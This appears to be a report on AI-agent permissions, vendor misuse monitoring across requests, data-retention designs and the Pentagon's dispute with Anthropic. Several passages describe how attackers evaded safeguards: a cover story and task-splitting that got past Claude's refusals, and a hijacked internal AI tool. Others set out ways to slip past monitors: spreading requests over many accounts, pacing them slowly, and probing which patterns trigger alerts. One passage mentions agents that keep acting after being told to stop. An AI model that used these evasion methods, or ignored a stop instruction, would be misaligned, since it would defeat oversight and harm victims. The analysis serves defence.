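A permission check enforces whatever permissions the customer has granted, even unwise ones. If the insurer's IT department raises the agent's limit to €1 million because too many payments were getting stuck, the payment system will approve the €48,000 payment. Uchibeke cites an industry study in which 90% of government organizations lacked controls that tie an agent's access to a particular purpose.

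Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, which shows how much can go wrong inside a customer's own systems. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), citing Binance's initial account, reported that the operation began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers, and later drained the funds through a third engineer's machine. They were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft, while Binance was trying to lock down its systems.

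On October 20, the attackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers, according to Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal argued that this was the only new part of the attack. The other steps, including the use of reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, did not require AI.

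InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), relaying a Yahoo Finance report, said that Binance's co-chief executive, Yi He, thought the theft might be connected to excessive access rights the company granted when it introduced its internal AI tools. As of late November, nobody had established the final technical cause, so we can't conclude from this case that tighter permissions on the AI tools would have prevented the theft.

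An internal tool shouldn't count as trustworthy just because it is internal. An intruder who takes it over gets whatever access the company gave the tool, and a vendor's classifier may not distinguish the intruder's requests from an employee's routine ones. Least privilege, which means granting only the access a task needs, limits the damage. A hijacked invoice agent with a €5,000 limit is much less useful to a thief than one with a €1 million limit.

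Permission to deploy software needs even tighter control, because anyone who can install new code in the payment system can delete the limit itself. No token or contract will help after that. The insurer should require a second person to approve any change to the payment rules, using a machine that neither the agent nor its tools can access.

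## Monitoring and data sovereignty

The insurer's payment system can catch ten payments of €4,800 that add up to €48,000 because it keeps a ledger. A vendor looking for misuse needs a similar record of earlier requests to compare with the latest one. Many customers may not let a vendor keep such a record, because their prompts contain sensitive information, such as medical reports at an insurer or unannounced deals at a bank, and laws or contracts often limit who may hold or read such information.

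A classifier can score a single request without storing the text, but monitoring across requests requires some record of earlier ones. In 2026, this need for records led first to a dispute over how long vendors may keep prompts, and then to two designs that leave the records with the customer.

### Why requests have to be linked

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the odds that an account belongs to someone planning a cyberattack are 1 to 100,000. The account asks which software a certain company's remote-access server runs. Plenty of honest people ask such things, but a misuser is twice as likely to. By Bayes' rule the vendor multiplies the odds by two, and gets 2 to 100,000. Nobody would block an account on that. But each further request of the same kind doubles the odds again:

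| Linked requests | Odds that the account is a misuser's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 100,000 |
| 10 | about 1 to 98 |
| 17 | about 1.3 to 1 |
| 20 | about 10 to 1 |

The attacker can avoid this by sending the 20 requests from 20 accounts. If the vendor can't tell that the accounts belong together, the odds for each one stay at 2 to 100,000. A vendor that deletes everything after each answer has the same problem even when the attacker uses only one account.

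The multiplication assumes that the requests are independent once we know whether the sender is a misuser. An honest user who has sent one such request would then be no more likely than any other honest user to send the next, and the same would be true of misusers. Real users don't behave like this. A penetration tester who asks one question about remote-access servers will probably ask 19 more. If the 20 requests carry only as much information as eight independent ones, the odds rise to 256 to 100,000, or about 1 to 390. A useful monitor therefore has to look for combinations of requests that honest work rarely produces, as well as count suspicious topics. Even at odds of 10 to 1, about one flagged account in eleven would be innocent, so a person should review each flagged account before the vendor bans it.

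The vendor could keep a running total for each account without storing the text. It would score each request, add the score to the total and delete the prompt. Anthropic already does part of this, since it keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Those agreements cover prompts and outputs, but not everything the vendor derives from them.

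Vendors have good reasons to keep the text of prompts for a while, because a running total of scores loses information. A request for a company's staff list may look suspicious only after a request about the same company's remote-access server, and the vendor can't tell from two separate scores that both requests concerned the same company. If the vendor learns of a new attack method, it can't rescore prompts it has already deleted. A reviewer who has only a number also can't clear an innocent customer.

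How long to keep it is a separate choice. An attacker who sends one request every two days puts 15 of them into a 30-day window, which leaves the odds at about 1 to 3. A longer window would catch slower attackers, but it would also expose more data if somebody broke in. Anthropic's explanations of its 30-day rule give no figures for how many more cases 30 days would catch than seven. (Some customers must keep logs by law anyway, which is a matter for the section on accountability.)

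### What vendor monitoring has caught

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. They told the model it was running defensive tests for a security firm, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points.

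The cover story and the small tasks mostly got past the model's trained refusals. The pattern revealed the attackers, and Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the victims. A vendor with no stored traffic could still have closed an account, but it could have told the victims much less.

The case is good evidence that linking requests can expose an attack that safeguards miss when they check requests one at a time. It is weaker evidence of how well monitoring works overall, because nobody knows how many similar campaigns went unnoticed and the monitoring did not prevent the first break-ins. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other companies could use to check their own systems.

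*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more recent operation, from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, that relied even more on memory. An AI agent attacked roughly 50 organizations, delegating tasks to other agents and keeping stolen credentials from one session to the next. A monitor that checks each session separately could miss the connection between a theft in one session and a login in another.

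### What data sovereignty means

Customers who refuse retention often give data sovereignty as the reason. The term covers four questions, and the same record can have a different answer to each:

- Where are the machines that store and process it?
- Which governments can legally order someone to hand it over?
- Who holds the keys that decrypt it?
- Which people and programs may read it?

Location is the easiest part of data sovereignty to advertise, but it covers both where data is stored and where it is processed. OpenAI lets customers choose a region for their data. If they choose the United States or Europe, OpenAI both stores the content and runs the model there. For Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and several others, it stores the content in the region but may process it elsewhere. Account details, usage statistics and other "system data" may leave any region. A customer that chooses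 a region outside the United States also needs OpenAI's approval for special abuse-monitoring terms.

Where data is stored doesn't alone determine whose law applies to it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a cloud or communications company subject to US jurisdiction must comply with a valid order, such as a warrant, for data it possesses or controls, even if the data is on a server abroad. Congress passed the act while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French approval, though the executive added that this had not happened. A Canadian court has similarly ordered OVHcloud, a French company, to produce data from servers outside Canada.

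European sovereign clouds deal with the problem to different degrees. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. EU residents run it through separate German companies, and it can keep working without AWS's other regions. But Amazon owns those companies, so a US court might decide that Amazon controls the data.

S3NS, a French provider controlled by the defense company Thales, runs Google's cloud software on its own infrastructure. In December 2025 it met SecNumCloud, a French government standard that limits foreign ownership to protect services from foreign laws. An order to Google would be much less useful there because Google doesn't operate the service. However, this arrangement may delay customers' access to the newest AI models or prevent it entirely.

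Encryption can also limit what a foreign order obtains. If a cloud company holds only encrypted data and the customer holds the key, the company has nothing readable to hand over, and the CLOUD Act doesn't itself require companies to be able to decrypt. But a model needs the prompt unencrypted to answer it, and a monitor needs it unencrypted to look for misuse, so the customer's key must be available some of the time. The protection therefore depends heavily on which programs may use the key, when they may use it and who controls them.

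### June: Anthropic keeps prompts for 30 days

Anthropic's retention rule for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect on June 9, 2026. It mainly affected organizations that had zero data retention (ZDR), since most others already had their data retained. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work, where any single version may look like an accident.

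By default, the rule barred Anthropic employees from opening retained conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. On Google Cloud, as on Bedrock today, the data stays with the host. Eligible customers could add their own encryption keys. In every case, though, another company held the customer's text for a month, and a court could order that company to produce it.

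Many regulated companies found this hard to accept, even if they understood the security argument. According to Anthropic, some said that only their own trained and cleared staff may read privileged legal material, inside information or drug-safety reports. Others said that adding another company to the list of those that hold their data meant notifying all their customers and changing contracts. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes Anthropic's later policy change to this pushback.

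Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, spent months working with Anthropic to turn the banks' objections into a specification. They worked out who should hold the data and the keys, what data automated review could access, and when a human might look at it. The list omits which country's laws apply to the data, which is unsurprising for American banks, though a German insurer would have included it.

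### August: OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on August 19, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule. OpenAI's existing safety systems for ZDR customers evaluated each interaction separately, and PSP extends them across related interactions. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives OpenAI's example of a series of requests that each look like ordinary research but together look like an attempted cyberattack.

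For a customer that keeps ZDR, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a process that runs roughly as follows:

1. The customer sets up encrypted storage under its own control, which holds the prompts and answers.
2. OpenAI's automated systems analyze related interactions together. They discard the content afterward, according to OpenAI's *Pacing our model development*.
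3. If they find signs of misuse, OpenAI receives an alert with only a category and a severity. The customer gets the full alert.
4. OpenAI uses the category and severity to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff don't get the content, even after a flag.
5. The customer investigates in its own records. If it wants to appeal or explain, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

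The same monitoring can help when nobody intends harm. OpenAI also wants to catch agents that keep acting after someone has told them to stop. Only a monitor that can compare the agent's latest action with an earlier instruction can detect this.

OpenAI also announced a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. By late November OpenAI offered ZDR with PSP as an option for API customers that meet its technical requirements, and it had published a white paper on the technology. If OpenAI gives a customer notice that a model no longer qualifies for reduced retention, one of two fallbacks applies:

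- Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages. Its staff may not read them unless the law requires it. Flagged content and a sample of other requests may remain there for automated review.
- Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. OpenAI can impose this if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

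The fallbacks are defensible because a vendor needs some way to investigate a serious threat, but they make OpenAI's promise conditional. A law firm that chose OpenAI on the promise that no OpenAI employee would read its prompts should plan how to respond if it receives the notice.

Zero data retention (ZDR) has some permanent gaps. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags and has a person review them. Some services don't qualify for ZDR, such as OpenAI's API for agents, which keeps working data until somebody deletes it. This matters to an insurer that wants an agent and not just a chatbot.

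### September: Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1. It has three main options, which customers can turn on separately: storage in their own cloud account, their own encryption keys, and review by automated systems only. If the insurer turns on all three, EFS works like this:

1. Prompts and answers go to the insurer's own storage account. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor the cloud host keeps a copy.
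2. The insurer encrypts the records with its own keys, decides who may open them and keeps an audit log.
3. Automated systems read a rolling window of traffic. They look for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that somebody has stolen a credential.
4. When they find something, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains neither prompts nor answers. The insurer's security team can collect it from storage or have it appear alongside its other security alerts.
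5. The insurer's staff look up the conversations in their own records and decide what to do.

Who operates the monitor depends on how the customer buys the model. On Bedrock and on the Google-managed version of Claude, the cloud host runs it, and the data stays in the host's environment. The host's employees may not read the conversations, whereas the retention terms for Fable 5.1 on Bedrock let AWS staff review flagged traffic.

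Bonifacic (2026) reported the change on November 23 in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, and Pogorelec described EFS as a public beta two days later. EFS covers Anthropic's own platform, Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's platform still to come. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and transfer the data.

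According to Bonifacic's subheading, the records are kept on customers' "own servers", which in the beta means storage that customers rent from Amazon or Google. A German insurer would control access and hold the keys, but an American company would still store the encrypted records. With EFS, the insurer can therefore give good answers about who holds the keys and who may read the data, but EFS hardly changes which countries' laws can apply to the data.

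Anthropic offers some eligible customers temporary ZDR for their internal applications until they move to EFS, and it can withdraw this, for instance in response to misuse. Meanwhile, some of the customers with the most sensitive data have the weakest monitoring across requests.

The table compares the retention rule with the two newer designs, with all of the customer-controlled options on.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
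|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text? | Anthropic or the cloud host | Customer | Customer, in a cloud account |
| Who controls the keys? | Anthropic or the host, unless an eligible customer adds its own | Customer | Customer |
| Who runs the monitor? | Anthropic or the host | OpenAI | Anthropic or the host |
| What can the vendor's or host's staff see? | Flagged conversations | Category and severity of an alert | No conversations |
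| Who investigates an alert? | Anthropic or the host | Customer; OpenAI decides on enforcement | Customer |

In August, before EFS existed, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said in 电脑商情在线's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to leave the case with the customer and keep only the alert. EFS moved Anthropic most of the way to OpenAI's position. The main remaining difference is what the vendor learns. OpenAI receives a signal and acts on it. Anthropic says its flags go directly to the customer, but did not say in its announcement whether its own enforcement team is also notified.

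### Can the customer verify any of this?

In both designs, software that the customer didn't write has to decrypt and read the customer's prompts. Because the insurer holds the key, it can cut the software off, and its audit log can show each use of the key. But the log can't show what the software did with the text after decrypting it. For that, the insurer has to trust the vendor or find a way to inspect the program while it runs. Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible and expects verification to be the hard part.

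Confidential computing could help, since the hardware can prove which program is reading the data. OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of customers on November 25, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). The product is in alpha and has no published price. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as confidential computing for prompts and answers while the model is processing them. Private Inference is part of an offer called Private Intelligence, which also includes PSP for safety review.

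凤凰网 sees a shift from vendors promising not to look at customer data to systems that prevent them from doing so. That is a fair description of the goal, but to reach it, the monitor also has to run in attested hardware, and somebody the customer trusts has to read its code. An independent auditor could review the code privately for many customers, so the vendor wouldn't have to publish it.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's team for this kind of infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges in the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. It's easy to see why each is difficult:

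- Every update changes the program's fingerprint. The customer must either approve each new version, which delays urgent fixes, or accept whatever the vendor releases, which weakens the guarantee.
- When the monitor malfunctions, the engineers can't look at the conversation that caused the fault.
- In an appeal, the vendor's staff have to judge a flag on text they can't read. The customer can show them the text, but then it gives up some of the confidentiality it was paying for. A law firm may not be allowed to make that trade, even if it is innocent.

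### An outsider with stolen credentials

Suppose a thief finds the insurer's API key in published code, much as the Storm-2139 group found keys to Microsoft's service. The thief uses the key to plan an attack on a hospital and spreads the work over 20 harmless-looking requests.

Under ordinary ZDR, the vendor checks each request separately and may let all of them through. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic could link the requests and have reviewers read them, but the reviewers wouldn't know whether the insurer had a contract to test the hospital's network. The insurer's security team would know immediately that it didn't, and could cancel the key within minutes. The insurer would also want to cancel it, because it pays for the thief's usage and might be blamed for the attack. Sending the alert to the customer therefore has little downside in this case and probably improves the response.

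An alert works only if somebody reads it. In the Chinese espionage campaign, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. An alert that arrives on Friday night and goes unread until Monday would be nearly useless against an attack at that speed. The vendor should be able to suspend a key automatically when an alert is severe enough, and the customer can restore it after checking. OpenAI's signal contains enough information for such a rule.

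A more capable thief who took over the insurer's cloud account as well as its API key could delete both the records and the alert. The insurer can make this harder by keeping the records in a separate account, in storage that nobody can erase for 30 days. The vendor could also keep a hash of each record, which would reveal a deletion or change without the vendor having to store the text. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for a million requests would take up only 32 megabytes.

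The designs are least convincing if the thief has keys from 20 companies and sends one request through each. Each company's records then contain only a single request, with odds of 2 to 100,000. One of Anthropic's original reasons for retention was that sophisticated misuse can spread over many accounts. A customer's storage holds the whole pattern if all the accounts belong to that customer, but if they belong to 20 customers, with separate stores and sets of keys, the monitor has to compare data from all of them. Neither company's announcement explains how. A vendor could compare network addresses, timing and risk scores without moving any prompts, although each of these reveals a little about the customer.

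### A customer that is itself the misuser

The customer may itself be the attacker, either a front company or a real business whose managers have decided to break into a competitor's network. An alert sent only to this customer warns the suspect, whose staff can then close the case, move to another vendor, or experiment until they learn which patterns trigger an alert. If the Chinese espionage group had passed as an eligible company and chosen review by its own staff, it would have received the alerts about its own activity.

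The 30-day rule handles this better than the newer designs because the reviewers don't work for the suspected customer. PSP handles it partly, since OpenAI learns that an account has triggered, for example, a severe cybersecurity alert and can suspend the account. But the suspect holds the evidence and may refuse to share it, so OpenAI may have to decide based on the alert's label alone. If one in eleven flagged accounts is innocent, suspending them all would be unfair to some honest businesses, but ignoring the label would be much worse for the victims. How well EFS handles it depends on whether Anthropic gets a notice it can act on. The real-time classifiers still check individual requests, but the attacker in this example has split the work to get past them.

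The two companies can reduce the danger by choosing carefully who gets these terms. Both limit them to eligible customers, and a large bank that regulators inspect is a much safer choice than an unknown security firm. Vetting can't catch every dangerous customer, though, and a trusted customer can become less trustworthy. Government customers are especially difficult because they are hard to refuse, even though they are easy to identify. With Claude Gov, Anthropic can't even see the risk scores.

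An independent reviewer would be a better remedy. The vendor and the customer could agree in advance on an outside firm with the necessary clearances. For the most severe alerts, that firm could open the flagged records and report only whether they showed misuse. The vendor's staff wouldn't see the customer's confidential text, and the customer wouldn't be judging its own conduct. The storage system would have to prevent early deletion, or the records might be gone before the reviewer could open them.

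A vendor that can't read a customer's content may still find evidence of misuse in its own business records. In August 2025, *The Guardian*, with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Microsoft opened a review and in September cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit in Israel's defense ministry.

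Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company had not accessed the customer's content during the review. It had examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft therefore enforced its ban on mass surveillance of civilians without listening to any calls.

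This is encouraging, but journalists started the process, not the vendor's own monitoring. Their leaked documents and inside sources showed Microsoft where to look. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May 2025, had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. *The Guardian* also reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center within days of the first article, well before the cutoff.

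The business records were useful partly because the misuse involved millions of recorded calls, which take up an unusual amount of storage. Billing records would not distinguish a conversation about making a pathogen more dangerous from one about making a vaccine, because the first needs no more computing than the second.

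## The vendor's power over the customer's operations

When Microsoft cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit in Israel's defense ministry, it used a power that every vendor running a service has. A vendor that can enforce limits can also refuse a request, change how the model behaves or withdraw the model. A customer's operational dependence is how much of its work would stop or get worse if the vendor did any of these things, and how long the customer would need to find a replacement.

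Operational dependence is a separate problem from data sovereignty, and solving one does little to solve the other. The insurer could keep every prompt in its own storage, under its own keys, and still lose the model behind its claims agent without warning. If a hospital runs open weights on machines rented from a foreign cloud company, the model's developer can't take the model away, but a foreign court might obtain the hospital's records.

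### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Late on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic shut down access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had just released. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, reported that the Trump administration had put export controls on the models after learning of a jailbreak. Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, had tipped off the administration.

The government made the decision and Anthropic carried it out. Export controls normally restrict transfers to foreign countries and foreign nationals, but a vendor that can't check every user's nationality overnight may be able to comply only by closing the service.

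Customers lost the two models with no time to prepare. The damage was probably modest, because few companies can rebuild a business process around a new model within days, and most could presumably go back to the model they had used the week before. Fable 5 was in use again by August, when Anthropic loosened its biology filter. The same order would have done much more harm if customers had relied on the model for a year.

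The episode shows a risk of vendor-side enforcement that doesn't depend on the vendor's intentions. All customers share the same safeguards, so everyone can lose the service because of one weakness in them, including customers who never misused it. A contract offers limited protection, since a vendor that promised 90 days' notice must still obey the government. An open-weights model on the insurer's own machines, or a model on an air-gapped server, would have kept running that weekend, whatever the law then required of the insurer.

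### Two designs for classified military work

The sharpest dispute over this power concerns the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. Two vendors offered the department very different arrangements.

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Its two prohibitions were mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

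In August 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either prohibition. Once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model doesn't change while it is running. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it for real work.

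OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs and updates the "safety stack", the filters and other protections around the model. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. OpenAI doesn't supply models for edge devices, computers outside the data center such as those on board drones.

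| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What enforces the limits? | The contract | The contract, OpenAI's classifiers and its cleared staff |
| Can the vendor see how the military uses the model? | No | At least partly, through the classifiers and staff |
| Can the vendor change the safeguards during use? | No | Yes |
| Can the vendor stop the service? | It can't shut down a model already in use | It can end the contract if the government breaches it |
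| What may the military do? | Anything lawful that the usage policy allows, which rules out the two prohibited uses | "All lawful purposes", subject to listed legal limits |

OpenAI's contract is the more permissive of the two on paper. It bars the military from using the model to independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so later changes to them would not loosen it. On March 2 the parties added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with data bought from brokers. Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement to use the model.

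OpenAI argues that its limits are more enforceable than Anthropic's, and it has a good case in one respect, because a vendor that can't see how a customer uses the model has to rely on the customer's honesty. But a classifier reads text, which often doesn't show whether a list of phone numbers belongs to Americans or whether an officer will approve a strike. Cleared staff could ask, if they can see enough of the operation to know when they should.

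OpenAI is also confident that a cloud-only model can't power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on board. That argument is persuasive for a drone that has to work without a radio link, but less so for a weapon that stays connected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he runs a rival company and wrote the memo hours after the Pentagon had dropped Anthropic.

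The comparison is reversed for operational dependence, which is greater with OpenAI. OpenAI can update a classifier so that it blocks a request it allowed the day before, whereas Anthropic could not make such a change to a Claude Gov model in use.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its two prohibitions.

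On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth turned the demand into a procurement rule by instructing officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The rule concerns what the contract permits, and OpenAI's agreement suggests that a vendor can accept it and still run its own filters.

The dispute then moved quickly:

- February 24: Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the term. Otherwise the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law it could use to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.
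- February 26: Amodei publicly refused.
- February 27: President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that Anthropic would continue serving the military for up to six months.
- March 3: Hegseth signed the formal determination, using two separate statutes.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, set out the Pentagon's fears in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, that the model might "drift" as Anthropic added new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The memo also accused Anthropic of demanding an approval role in operations. Michael later explained that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one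 of the prohibitions.

An Anthropic executive had added to the distrust by asking a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

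### The California ruling

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under each statute go to a different court. It challenged the label under section 3252, a procurement law for national security systems, in San Francisco. Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27.

Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin read it as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. By then, the government no longer relied on the idea that Anthropic had a backdoor, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

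The remaining claim was that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic. The California court concluded that the government was punishing the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had violated its right to due process by acting without advance notice. The government's own conduct counted against it. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract, and in April agencies were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

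The government's more careful concern was that Anthropic could secretly change a future model before delivering it. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to use it. Testing is a real safeguard, though testers can't rule out behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. That limit applies equally to every other vendor's models, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

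Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could choose any vendor, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

The second label relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that this is a different authority from section 3252 and that Congress allowed only that court to hear challenges under it. In April the court refused to suspend the label while it considered the case. On September 25 it upheld the label by two votes to one.

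The outcome depended largely on the wording of the 2018 act. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao read "manipulate" as to skillfully arrange, operate or control something, and "deny" as to decline to grant or allow it. Neither verb, read this way, requires a bad motive, and Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

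Anthropic replied that it had no kill switch. The majority accepted this but found it insufficient, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is the ruling's strongest argument for the government, since a customer that needs the newest model depends on its vendor's future decisions even if the vendor can't alter the current model. But the argument applies to every AI vendor, because they all train the next versions of their own models.

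The two courts disagreed most directly about free speech. The D.C. majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy, but found that the advocacy hadn't caused the label. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin had noted that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. Anthropic's refusal and that statement were the same document, so the timing fits both readings.

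The rulings are easier to reconcile on the statutes. Bot Mutiny reported that the D.C. majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the 2018 act and did not decide the free speech claim. Henderson argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Henderson warned that, on the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

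*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) agrees with Henderson on the history, arguing that Congress had other threats in mind and that the majority relied too heavily on a dictionary. CCIA, a trade association whose members sell technology to the government, has an obvious interest in the same conclusion.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* lists former CIA director Leon Panetta among the request's supporters. The court had not decided by November 20. That day, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that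 the court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the label under the 2018 act stays in force.

### What the rulings mean for a vendor's design

Under the D.C. ruling, a vendor can't protect itself by giving up technical control and relying on its contract. Anthropic had done this with Claude Gov, for which it had no kill switch, and the court still ruled against it. Training the next version and refusing a contract term were sufficient grounds.

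A vendor that can enforce its limits technically is even more exposed. If "manipulate" means to control and "deny" means to decline to allow, an OpenAI-run classifier that blocks a military request fits those words better than anything Anthropic did. OpenAI isn't in danger as long as the Secretary is content with its agreement, but that protection depends on the Secretary's discretion rather than on its design, which is Henderson's point about replacements.

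Lin's ruling is more favorable to both kinds of vendor, though not equally. A limit that the vendor discloses in advance is hard to describe as sabotage, whether a contract or a filter enforces it. But Anthropic had an easier case because it demonstrably couldn't interfere with a running model. A vendor with live control would have to persuade a court that it wouldn't abuse that control, which is much harder than proving it has none. Recording every change to the filters and telling the customer about each one in advance would help.

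Neither ruling applies to ordinary companies. An insurer, for example, can't label its vendor a national security risk. It can rely only on its contract and its ability to leave.

### Should a vendor have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Anthropic's defenders would say it only declined to sell a product for two purposes. The more important question is whether a vendor should be able to forbid a lawful use at all.

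Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons mainly concerned reliability. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet do this work dependably and that a mistake could be very serious. A model's developer has usually seen more of its failures than any customer has, so its warnings deserve weight. But if the limit rests on reliability, it should lapse once a model passes tests that both sides accept. The Pentagon also has its own testers, who might judge the risk differently.

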